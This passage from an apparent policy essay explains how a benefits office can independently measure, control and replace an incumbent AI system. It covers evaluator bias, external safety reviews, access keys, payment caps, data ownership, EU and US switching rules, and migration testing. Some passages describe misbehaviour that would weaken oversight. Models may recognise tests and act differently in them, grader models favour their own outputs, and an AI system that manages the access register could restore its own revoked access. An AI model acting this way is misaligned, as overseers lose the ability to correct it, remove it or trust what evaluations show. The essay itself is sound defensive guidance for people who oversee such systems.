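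Observers can also measure fraud that they fail to stop. *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that placed observers at 156 randomly chosen polling stations, out of 3,164 in Moscow, in December 2011. The ruling party, United Russia, received about 36 per cent of the vote at stations with these observers and 47 per cent at the others. Because the stations were chosen at random, the 11-point gap is a fair estimate of how much the party gained from fraud that observers could prevent. But about 95 per cent of Moscow's stations had no such observer, and United Russia kept its national majority.

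When observers monitored elections in Ghana, some of the fraud moved to places they weren't watching. For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln sent observers to randomly chosen registration centres before the 2008 election, when parties had reason to register people who weren't entitled to vote. In constituencies with observers, registrations rose about a sixth less in the areas observers visited than in the areas they didn't. Some of the deterred registrations apparently moved to nearby areas. In *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (2019), Asunka, Brierley and colleagues found something similar on polling day in 2012. Observers reduced fraud at their own stations, but where one party dominated, its activists shifted fraud to stations without observers.

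Displacement also makes a check look more effective than it is. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have had 60 bogus registrations. An observer in one area cuts its number to 40, but 10 of the 20 deterred registrations move next door, raising the number there to 70. Someone comparing the two areas would conclude that the observer prevented 30 bogus registrations, but the total fell by only 10. To address this, Ichino and Schündeln also left some whole constituencies without observers and used those for comparison.

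The office equivalent would be a manager who knows that reviewers check housing claims and so moves doubtful ones into a category that nobody samples. Moving them becomes pointless if reviewers sample every category and nobody can predict which claims they will pick.

### Models that grade their own work

An office that sends thousands of letters a week can't have people read them all, so it may use a language model to grade them. If the grader is the incumbent system or a closely related model, the grades may favour the incumbent.

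In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models summarise news articles and then judge pairs of summaries. The models rated their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. GPT-4 could also pick out its own text about 73.5 per cent of the time without special training. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, those models' preference for it increased roughly in proportion, which suggests that recognition causes at least part of the bias.

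These are old models, and a preference for one's own work isn't always a bias. A model that writes better letters should give its own letters higher marks. To separate bias from justified preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known right answers, such as mathematics and programming. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, because they were right more often. But when models were wrong, they still tended to prefer their own answers, and stronger models did so more. Having the models reason before judging reduced the problem. The bias that remains matters to an office deciding whether to replace a system, because the office most needs to find the cases in which the incumbent is wrong.

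A different model may also be a biased judge. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved. Two products from different companies may therefore miss the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

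### Models that recognise a test

Separate graders don't help if the system behaves differently during the test. In the shutdown experiments, some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a puzzle. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests more directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

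METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised the problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Some of the reassurance therefore came from outcomes outside the tests, and an office can collect that kind of evidence for itself.

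Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this changes what transparency can achieve. When a US court can't inspect COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, the obstacle is a trade secret, which the law could force the company to disclose. But seeing everything inside an advanced model, including its training logs, doesn't settle whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Rost bases the wider theory on six cases that he rated alone, and accepts that the arrangements with the most capable AI may look worse only because their institutions are weaker.

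His conclusion is a little too pessimistic for an office. Reviewers don't have to understand a model to find out that it refused a pension to someone entitled to one. Disclosure is less useful for predicting how the model would behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Much of the public safety evidence about a commercial model comes from the company that sells it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the report's risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it should not count as independent, since the report assesses Claude models.

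*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Anthropic had argued that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers didn't intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

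This is less reassuring than plain agreement would have been. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the conclusion may not apply to its more capable successor. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, but a veto right makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked others.

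Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

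The first large result came on November 5, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be true, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's estimate.

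The evaluators saw a more precise estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than the public version of the August report gave. Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible but would have left readers with the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

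OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request to see more and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

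*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell its staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

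The most useful term may be Transluce's right to describe the restrictions. It will report what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If Transluce finds no problems, readers can then tell whether it saw the relevant files.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has a small staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. The last point is the strongest, since METR itself notes, according to Bot Mutiny, that criticising redactions could affect its future access. But METR has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR has no power to stop anything itself, but it can inform people who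 have the power to act, which is valuable.

Cotra's deeper worry, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk that AI escapes human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those particular tests. Even with better access, evaluators would still rely on judgement that outsiders can't check, so she would like more of the evidence to be public.

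None of these evaluations is likely to show how often a benefits office's own system wrongly refuses people, so the office has to measure that itself. The office has added prompts, records and links to other software, and an evaluator who tests only the model may miss their effect, as Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face pointed out in October.

### Measuring an incumbent independently

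The office can start with outcomes that other bodies already record. The tribunal records which refusals it overturned, the payments bank records who received money, and a complaints service records who went without. These bodies should send their records directly to the reviewers, and the AI system should have no permission to edit the reviewers' copy. Because most wrongly refused claimants never appeal, the office also needs to contact some of them, for example by telephoning a random selection of people it turned down. However, outcomes arrive slowly. An appeal may take six months, and the system may have changed by then.

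Random samples give a quicker answer. After each month closes, someone outside the programme draws claims at random, and caseworkers decide them again without seeing what the system decided. The draw has to include claims that the system passed to people, or it will miss the trick of avoiding hard cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the sample contains *n* claims, the estimate will usually fall within about

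2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the truth. With an error rate of 4 per cent and 400 claims, that is about 2 percentage points either way, so the office would learn that the rate is probably somewhere between 2 and 6 per cent. Halving the margin would take 1,600 claims.

Even the smaller sample would show that the monthly report is misleading. Reviewers would find about 16 errors in 400 claims, whereas the reported rate of 0.4 per cent implies only one or two. Reviewing 400 claims every quarter, at half an hour each, would take 800 hours a year, or about half of one caseworker's time.

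Caseworkers also make mistakes, so counting every disagreement as the system's error would be unfair to the incumbent. If the system is wrong on 4 per cent of claims and caseworkers are independently wrong on 3 per cent, they will disagree on nearly 7 per cent. A second caseworker should therefore settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system.

Samples of ordinary work may contain few rare but serious cases, such as a claimant fleeing violence whose records contradict each other. The office needs hidden test cases for these situations, which are invented claims with known answers that arrive through the normal channel and look like real ones. Someone outside the team that tunes the system should write them and keep the answers, and the payments department needs a way to block any money the system awards on them. The test writers should replace used cases regularly,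 because staff who see a failure will adjust the prompts to fix it, and the case will then show only whether the fix worked.

The office can also compare results on the hidden tests with those on the random sample. Suppose the system gets 1 per cent of routine test claims wrong but 4 per cent of similar real ones. The tests may be too easy, the answers may have leaked, or the system may recognise the tests. The office might not be able to tell which, but in each case it should trust the sample of real claims more.

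When people can't grade every letter, an AI judge can help. It should come from a different developer than both the current system and the proposed replacement, so that it isn't biased towards a related model. The letters it sees should carry no sign of which system wrote them. It should judge each pair twice, in both orders, because some models favour whichever answer comes first. People should then grade a few hundred of the same letters to find out where the judge goes wrong.

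Both systems should face the same sampled claims and hidden tests, with the same people settling disagreements. An office that carefully measures its incumbent but accepts a salesperson's figures for the rival will also overestimate the gain from switching, and could pay 16 million to move to a system that is no better.

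## Who owns the money, data and access the system uses

Suppose a fair comparison shows that the rival is better, and the review board orders the switch. The benefits office must then take back everything the old system used, including the payment account, the case files and the logins to other software. If the supplier owns some of these, or only the old system can reach them, the office may be unable to switch.

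An AI system needs to use accounts and records, but it doesn't need to own them. An office that keeps ownership can withdraw the system's access whenever it likes. But an office can give up ownership without noticing, for example if the supplier's engineer sets everything up under the supplier's own account.

### What may be missing on removal day

The table shows what could happen if the office had failed to keep ownership of each item.

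| What the system uses | Who may hold it | What happens on removal day |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The supplier, as a prepaid balance | The office may lose the unspent money and have to find more for the successor |
| Payment authority | The system, as the only approved sender | Payments stop until the bank approves another sender |
| Passwords and keys | The system or the supplier's engineers | The office may be locked out while the old system can still get in |
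| Cloud accounts | The supplier | The supplier can close them, along with anything else the office runs there |
| Records | The supplier's database | Caseworkers can't see who is waiting or why a claim failed |
| Fine-tuned weights | The supplier | The office has to train the successor again |
| Prompts | The supplier's settings page | Staff rewrite years of corrections from memory |
| Stored memory | The supplier | The successor asks claimants for facts they have already given |

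Losing payment authority or keys does damage within hours or days, because claimants expect their money on time. A successor without the old system's prompts or weights can still start, but it performs worse for some months.

Passwords and other access keys are harder to take back than money because two parties can hold the same one. The office may recover the password to its payments software while a copy remains in a script the old system wrote a year ago. The office therefore has to cancel the old keys as well as get new ones.

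It can be unclear who owns fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples from the office's own work, so the result combines the supplier's model with the office's data. Even if the office owns the changes, they may be useless without the supplier's underlying model. The examples are easier to move, and the office can use them to train a successor. Tran lists rebuilding fine-tuned assets as a cost of leaving a cloud provider, along with replacing identity-management and monitoring services.

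*The New US Federal AI Policy*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, asks whether an AI agent could pass its context and memory to the next supplier when a government rebids the work. If it can't, the incumbent might raise its price and use up the expected savings from AI. Forrester recommends that all the data an AI system captures should remain government property. That is sensible, but a system may store its notes about claimants as lists of numbers that only one model can use, so the contract should require the supplier to hand over the original text too.

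### How Mexico's ruling party lost its advantage

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), at first under other names, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Kenneth Greene argues in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) that the party kept winning largely because it could use the state's resources against its rivals. State companies provided jobs for supporters, contracts for friendly businesses and money for campaigns.

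These resources also affected who was willing to challenge the PRI. People who joined the opposition risked losing a job or a contract, so those who joined tended to have strong convictions, and they chose platforms too extreme for most voters. Greene's surveys of opposition activists fit this account, since people who had joined when opposing the PRI was harder held more extreme views than later recruits. An entrenched AI system could also discourage challengers, because a rival supplier that expects the incumbent to keep the records and accounts has little reason to prepare a serious bid.

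After a debt crisis in 1982, the government began selling and closing its companies. It owned 1,155 that year and little more than 200 by the mid-1990s. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. Greene attributes these defeats largely to the loss of patronage, since the party had survived earlier economic failures while it still had resources to hand out.

The timing fits Greene's argument, but Mexico's currency crash in 1994 and 1995 also turned voters against the government, and a 1996 reform made the electoral institute independent. The reform also gave opposition parties generous public funding, which supports Greene's wider point because it narrowed the gap in resources. One country's history can't show how much each change contributed. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 while it still owned a large business empire, after one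 of its former leaders ran separately and split its vote.

Mexico's sale of state companies did not fully separate them from the ruling party, the PRI. In 1993, the PRI's leaders invited about thirty of the country's richest businessmen to dinner, including several who had bought state companies, and asked them for an average of $25 million each. The government also kept Pemex, the national oil company. In 2003, the electoral institute fined the PRI 1 billion pesos because 500 million pesos had reached its 2000 campaign through the Pemex workers' union. An office makes a similar mistake if it moves its accounts from the AI system to a consultant who depends on the system's supplier.

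The comparison with the PRI is weaker on how resources protect an incumbent. The PRI used resources to win people over, whereas controlling an account protects an AI system mainly because work stops without the account. Still, contractors who are paid promptly through the system may come to defend it.

### Powers that someone else holds

Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) examines when autocrats give away real power. For 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, she checked whether the rules named a successor to the leader and whether other politicians held important ministries, such as defence, for long periods. Regimes with these arrangements were more likely to pass power to a new leader peacefully. A defence minister with independent support can resist a ruler who tries to stay too long, and a named successor gives other politicians someone to unite behind.

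Meng argues that rulers share power in this way mainly when they start out weak. Some of those rulers might have left peacefully anyway, so the arrangements may only partly explain why they did. A peaceful handover can also be followed by another long reign. In Cameroon, President Ahmadou Ahidjo resigned in 1982 and Prime Minister Paul Biya succeeded him, as the constitution provided. Biya was still president more than forty years later.

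Meng's point about weakness applies to suppliers too. An AI supplier is usually weakest before the office signs the contract. Three years later, it could charge heavily to return any accounts, keys or files it holds, so the office should settle who holds them before signing. The finance department could hold the payment account, the security team the keys and the records department the case files. None of them should report to the manager who runs the AI system.

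### Lending access without giving it away

The office first gives the AI system its own identity, which no person or other program shares. When the system needs the case files, it requests a temporary key from an identity service, the software that checks who may open what. The key opens only those files and stops working after, say, an hour. To remove the system, an administrator disables its identity from outside the system. The system then can't get another key, and any forgotten copies of the last one stop working within the hour. Disabling the identity doesn't delete data the system has already copied.

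If the identity service automatically replaces keys that expire every hour, the AI system will keep its access for years unless someone stops it. The permission to request keys therefore needs its own end date, perhaps a year away, which only a person can extend.

This safeguard fails if the same AI system manages the access register, the list of who may use what, because the system could then restore its own access. An office could easily hand over that job, since resetting passwords and opening accounts is routine clerical work. A more ordinary danger is that the register omits one of the system's accounts by mistake. The administrator would then close every account on the list and honestly report that none remained. The office can catch this by comparing the register with the bank's own record of who logged in, much as researchers in Afghanistan compared two copies of the same vote tally.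 People should also manage the system's entries in the register, even if the system handles everyone else's.

The next safeguard is a spending cap enforced by the bank or the payments department. The cap has to leave room for normal work. If the office pays out 5 million a month and sets the cap at 5.5 million, the system could send half a million to the wrong people on top of its usual payments, or far more in place of them. Limits on single payments have a similar weakness, since a system that can't send 10,000 at once may be able to send 1,000 ten times. Purchases for the system's own use, such as computing time, should also have a cap.

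Separate approval catches some of the errors that a cap misses. The system prepares a payment, and someone else releases it with a key the system can't use. But an office that makes 10,000 payments a month makes about 500 each working day, and checking each for one minute would take an employee more than eight hours. Approvers will probably start releasing payments without checking them. They would do better to concentrate on risky payments, such as those to bank accounts the office has never paid before. If these make up 3 per cent of the total, checking all 300 for ten minutes each takes 50 hours a month. The approver needs to see the claimant's original letter about the new account, because the AI system's summary could contain the same mistake as the payment.

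Cloud accounts should be in the office's name, with the supplier as a guest. Even then, the supplier can keep control if it can recover the account and the office can't. This happens when password-reset messages go to an engineer at the supplier, or when the account belongs to a larger one that the supplier controls. An office employee can check by logging in as the owner, without the supplier's help, and confirming that the office could remove the supplier's access.

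The system also shouldn't be able to open accounts, issue keys or pass its permissions to other software, because the access it grants may remain after the system is removed. A programmer might accidentally get around this ban by using their own login to run a script the system wrote, then leaving it running for years. A complete ban is also impractical if the office bought the system to set up accounts for new employees. In that case, the system could propose each account for a person to create.

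Some offices will find that too slow. They could instead link every permission the system grants to the system's own identity, so that disabling the system cancels them all. This would remove its helpers, but it would also lock out every employee whose account the system had opened. Before removing the system, someone has to separate the permissions that people still need from those that should end with it.

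### What US agencies must put in their contracts

Controlling keys carefully doesn't help an agency whose contract lets the supplier keep its data. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out what federal agencies should ask for. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts they renew or extend after that.

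Agencies must include contract terms that reduce the risk of switching suppliers becoming too expensive. The memorandum's examples are transfer of the supplier's knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear licensing and prices. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent.

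Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier to transfer data and derived products, agree on usable formats and identify anything that could cut off the agency's access. By then the supplier has lost the business and has less reason to be generous, so the terms agreed at the start matter more. OMB also wants agencies to set criteria for retiring a system where practicable, and suggests that a change in cost, performance or needs may be a reason to reconsider the system.

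The memorandum's examples of protection against lock-in don't include passwords or payment authority, so an agency could obtain everything on the list and still be unable to get into its accounts. The memorandum also excludes intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, and common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. A word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI would probably still fall under the rules, but they may not cover some of the third-party software through which agencies use Claude and other models.

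### The European right to switch

The European Union gives customers a legal right to switch suppliers, so they don't have to negotiate for one. Its Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025, and covers "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. A supplier can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move while keeping the service running. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, it can take up to seven months, so leaving could take nine months. The customer can extend the transition once.

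After the transition, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. The supplier must then erase it, so that no copies remain that might otherwise outlast the system. Erasure could also destroy evidence of past errors, so an office that suspects any should copy the logs first.

The right covers the data a customer puts in and the data generated by its use of the service. For the benefits office, this would probably include prompts, case records and the text of stored memory. The Act excludes material protected by the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets, which probably rules out fine-tuned weights based on a private model. If so, the office could take its training examples but not the resulting weights. M-25-22 goes further, but each US agency has to get the terms into its contract. An office that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers largely avoids the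 problem.

Suppliers have fewer duties when they have built most of a service's main features for one customer and don't sell it widely. For example, the ban on switching charges doesn't apply to them. An agency with a heavily customised AI system may therefore have weaker rights, even though it will find switching harder.

For other services, the ban takes effect on January 12, 2027. Until then, suppliers can charge only what the switch costs them. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that customers will still have to pay ordinary service fees and any penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. They may also need engineers to reconnect applications and have to pay two suppliers during the changeover. Even after the ban, a customer that keeps the old service while copying data to a second one can be charged for the transfer at cost. The European Commission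 has written model contract clauses for all types of cloud service, but their use is voluntary, according to *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, a page from the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

The Act may soon change. On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on a package of amendments to digital law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments are not yet law, because the EU institutions still have to negotiate them (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

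An earlier draft of that position would exempt some contracts made on or before September 12, 2025 from most of the switching duties. *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that the exemptions would cover services that suppliers had largely adapted to one customer, as well as services from small and some mid-sized suppliers. Neither exemption would cover basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply. The draft would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

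Greenberg Traurig points to two larger uncertainties that the draft does not address. Lawyers disagree about whether many kinds of online software count as data processing services, and the same question could arise for an AI model that customers reach through a supplier's interface. It is also unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move its data. An office that could only move its data might have to keep paying for a system it had removed.

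### How often customers actually leave

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that less than 1 per cent of cloud customers switch supplier each year. Many customers thought the costs of switching, or of using several clouds, outweighed the benefits.

This figure doesn't show that rights like those in the Data Act fail, because British law gave customers no equivalent, and some customers surely stayed because they were satisfied. The obstacles to switching that the CMA identified included fees for transferring data, which a law can ban. But customers also struggled because clouds have different features and interfaces and their employees' skills didn't carry over between them, and a right to take the data away solves neither problem.

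In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that transfer fees hardly matter. They cite a report for the European Commission that found one-off transfer costs came to less than 1 per cent of yearly cloud spending. They expect customers to worry much more about reconfiguring data, running both systems and paying for duplicate licences. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began waiving the fees for customers who left completely. Hogg and Bulla object that most customers move only part of their work, and more slowly than the waivers allow.

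The CMA took the fees more seriously, especially for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. An average could hide these customers' difficulties, and a benefits office with ten years of case files may be one such customer. Even so, the fees would be small compared with the other costs of switching. If the imaginary office spent 10 million a year on cloud services, a fee of 1 per cent would be 100,000, compared with a switching cost of 16 million by year 2. A fee ten times as high would still be about 6 per cent of that cost.

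In March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft instead of opening a formal investigation into cloud services under its newer powers, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. By October, both companies had dropped their fees for customers who moved data to another supplier, but access remained an obstacle. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and access across different clouds, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). In November it was asking developers for evidence on the subject through a questionnaire that closed on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

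Formal rights don't seem to be enough to get customers to switch suppliers, but they also protect customers who stay. A supplier that could lawfully keep the case files could demand almost any price for them, and a right to retrieve the files limits what it can demand. The usual work and expense of moving depend more on how the office set up its accounts, keys and records, often years earlier.

An office can test an export before it renews the contract, as Nordqvist suggests, even if it doesn't have a bank's legal duty to plan its exit. The test would show which files, permissions, integrations and logs need separate work. Because the supplier still wants the renewal, the office can make fixing those gaps a condition of signing.

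## Keeping a tested replacement ready

If the export test works, the benefits office can move its case files out, but it still needs another system, or people, to process them. Preparing a replacement means building the connections and tests before anyone wants to remove the current system. Most offices will eventually need those connections and tests, because AI suppliers regularly retire models that customers still use.

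### Keeping the office's rules outside the model

Preparation starts with a common format for the model's inputs and outputs. In the benefits office, each answer might contain a decision, the legal rule behind it and the documents it relies on, always in the same order. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into one format before any other software uses it. The payments system then only has to read that format, whichever model produced the answer.

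Some models fail at this first step. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a product that answers questions, mainly for call-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. The product needs answers in XML, which labels each part of a text so that other software can read it. Verint rejected two of the eleven candidates, both open-weight models from OpenAI, because they couldn't produce XML reliably. A third, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct answers to its prompt.

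The office also needs to keep its policy rules outside the model. In Wei and Shu's design for armed forces, the supplier's model only produces analysis. Software that the army controls chooses which model gets a task, checks the output against the army's rules, sends difficult cases to a person and logs each step. The benefits office might have a rule that a person must approve any refusal to a family with children. If the payments software enforces that rule, the rule will still apply after the model is replaced. If the rule is only in a prompt, the new model may apply it differently, and nobody may notice until a family goes without money.

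This separation has limits. An instruction to give claimants the benefit of the doubt requires judgement, so the office can only test how each model applies it. The software around the model can also become hard to replace, especially if only the contractor who wrote it understands it.

### A test set from real work

A replacement with a better average score can still be worse at some of the work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. GPT-5.5's average score was 1.9 to 7.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on 5 to 8.3 per cent of the questions. On each of those questions, the success rate fell by at least 20 points and chance was an unlikely explanation. The same share of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly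 claims would be 500 to 830. The average score wouldn't show whether those claims were changes of address or applications from disabled people.

The format of a replacement's answers matters too. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small formatting differences were ignored. A caseworker reading the answers might never notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

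The office therefore needs tests based on its own claims. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio uses such tests. Staff run the tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts for any tasks that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then check the current workload and add tests for whatever still goes wrong. The paper reports that Tursio's first move to a new model took a couple of months and that this method cut the time to a couple of weeks. Some of the time saved may have come from experience with the first move.

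Verint's team tested candidates on 51 of the company's own questions and on public ones. They used automatic graders to save time, but first compared the grades with human judgements. On the company's questions, one widely used grader accepted an estimated 69 per cent of wrong answers, and the best one accepted about 38 per cent. These estimates rest on few wrong answers, but the error rates were high enough that Casey and colleagues adjusted their comparisons to account for them. Human assessors also made mistakes, such as approving an answer that told a pensioner's spouse the benefits cap didn't apply when the source text said it might.

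Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files, because no single candidate covered both file processing and every region. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered best, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four regions compared. On Verint's own questions, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model (plausible range 4 to 16).

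The team also tried three ways of rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, and none clearly beat the original. This counts against the assumption that an office's prompt corrections lose much of their value when it changes models. But Verint's product had one well-defined task, and the tests were only in English. Casey and colleagues report how they chose the replacements, but not how well those models later served customers.

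### Handing over the work

Once a candidate passes the tests, it runs alongside the incumbent for a month to show how it handles current claims. Both systems receive every claim, but only the incumbent's decisions take effect. If they disagree on 600 claims (6 per cent), caseworkers would need 300 hours to resolve them all at half an hour each, so they might resolve a random sample of 200 instead.

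Nobody receives the successor's letters during parallel running, so the office can't learn whether claimants understand them. To find out, it transfers real work to the successor in stages, starting with perhaps 1 per cent of claims. It should choose these claims at random, because the successor's supporters might otherwise pick easy ones. A hundred claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show that letters are going to old addresses or that the bank is rejecting payments. At the next stage, 10 per cent, reviewers can judge quality from 1,000 claims a month.

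Switching systems is risky, which is a reason to move in stages even though it is slower. Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*, reports that changes to computer systems were the root cause of 38 per cent of the major incidents that banks reported in 2025. People who want to keep the incumbent system can legitimately cite this figure, though it doesn't show what share of changes go wrong.

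At each stage, the office needs to be able to return to the incumbent system. The successor must record its work in the office's common format, so that the incumbent can pick up a half-finished claim, and the old contract has to last beyond the transfer. The office should also decide in advance what would trigger a return, for example an error rate above 5 per cent. Otherwise people who favour one system or the other will argue about it when problems arise.

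The office can't return to the old system after wiping it, so removing that system conflicts with keeping it as a fallback. One solution is to end the old system's access permanently once the successor has handled all the work for 60 days without the office switching back.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) covers this last step in *Statement 41* of its AI technical standard, published in July 2025. It tells government agencies to keep compliance records, disable the resources dedicated to the system, wipe or repurpose the system's servers and storage, and end its cloud services so that no data remain. For AI agents, its addendum also covers each agent's processes, memory, tools and logs.

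Someone should test each of the old system's keys to confirm that it fails, because a completed checklist doesn't prove that access has ended. They should then watch the logs of the bank and other connected systems for a month, in case a forgotten script still tries to use a key.

### When the supplier retires the model

The supplier may decide when a model has to be replaced. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it might shut down a model, and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. About once a year, Verint has had to replace a retired model in every product that used it.

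In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to study what customers do with that notice. The search found 22,555 code changes in 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged only 62 per cent to be genuine moves away from a retired model, so Kim adjusted the main results.

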